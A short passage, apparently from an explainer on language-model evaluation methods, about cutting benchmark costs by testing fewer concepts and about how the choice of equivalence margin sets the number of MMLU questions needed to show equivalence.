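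The team can also save money on testing by running the expensive benchmarks on fewer concepts. Yang and colleagues ran their cheap benchmarks on all 500 concepts and the expensive ones on 50, using the same 50 for nearly every method to keep the comparisons fair. The choice of equivalence margin affects the cost even more. If 14 per cent of the results change, which is typical of Singh's MMLU comparisons, the team needs about 12,000 questions for an 80 per cent chance of showing equivalence within ±1 point, 3,000 within ±2 and 1,330 within ±3, assuming no true change. If even the widest acceptable margin needs too many questions, Singh advises reporting the difference and its interval without claiming equivalence.
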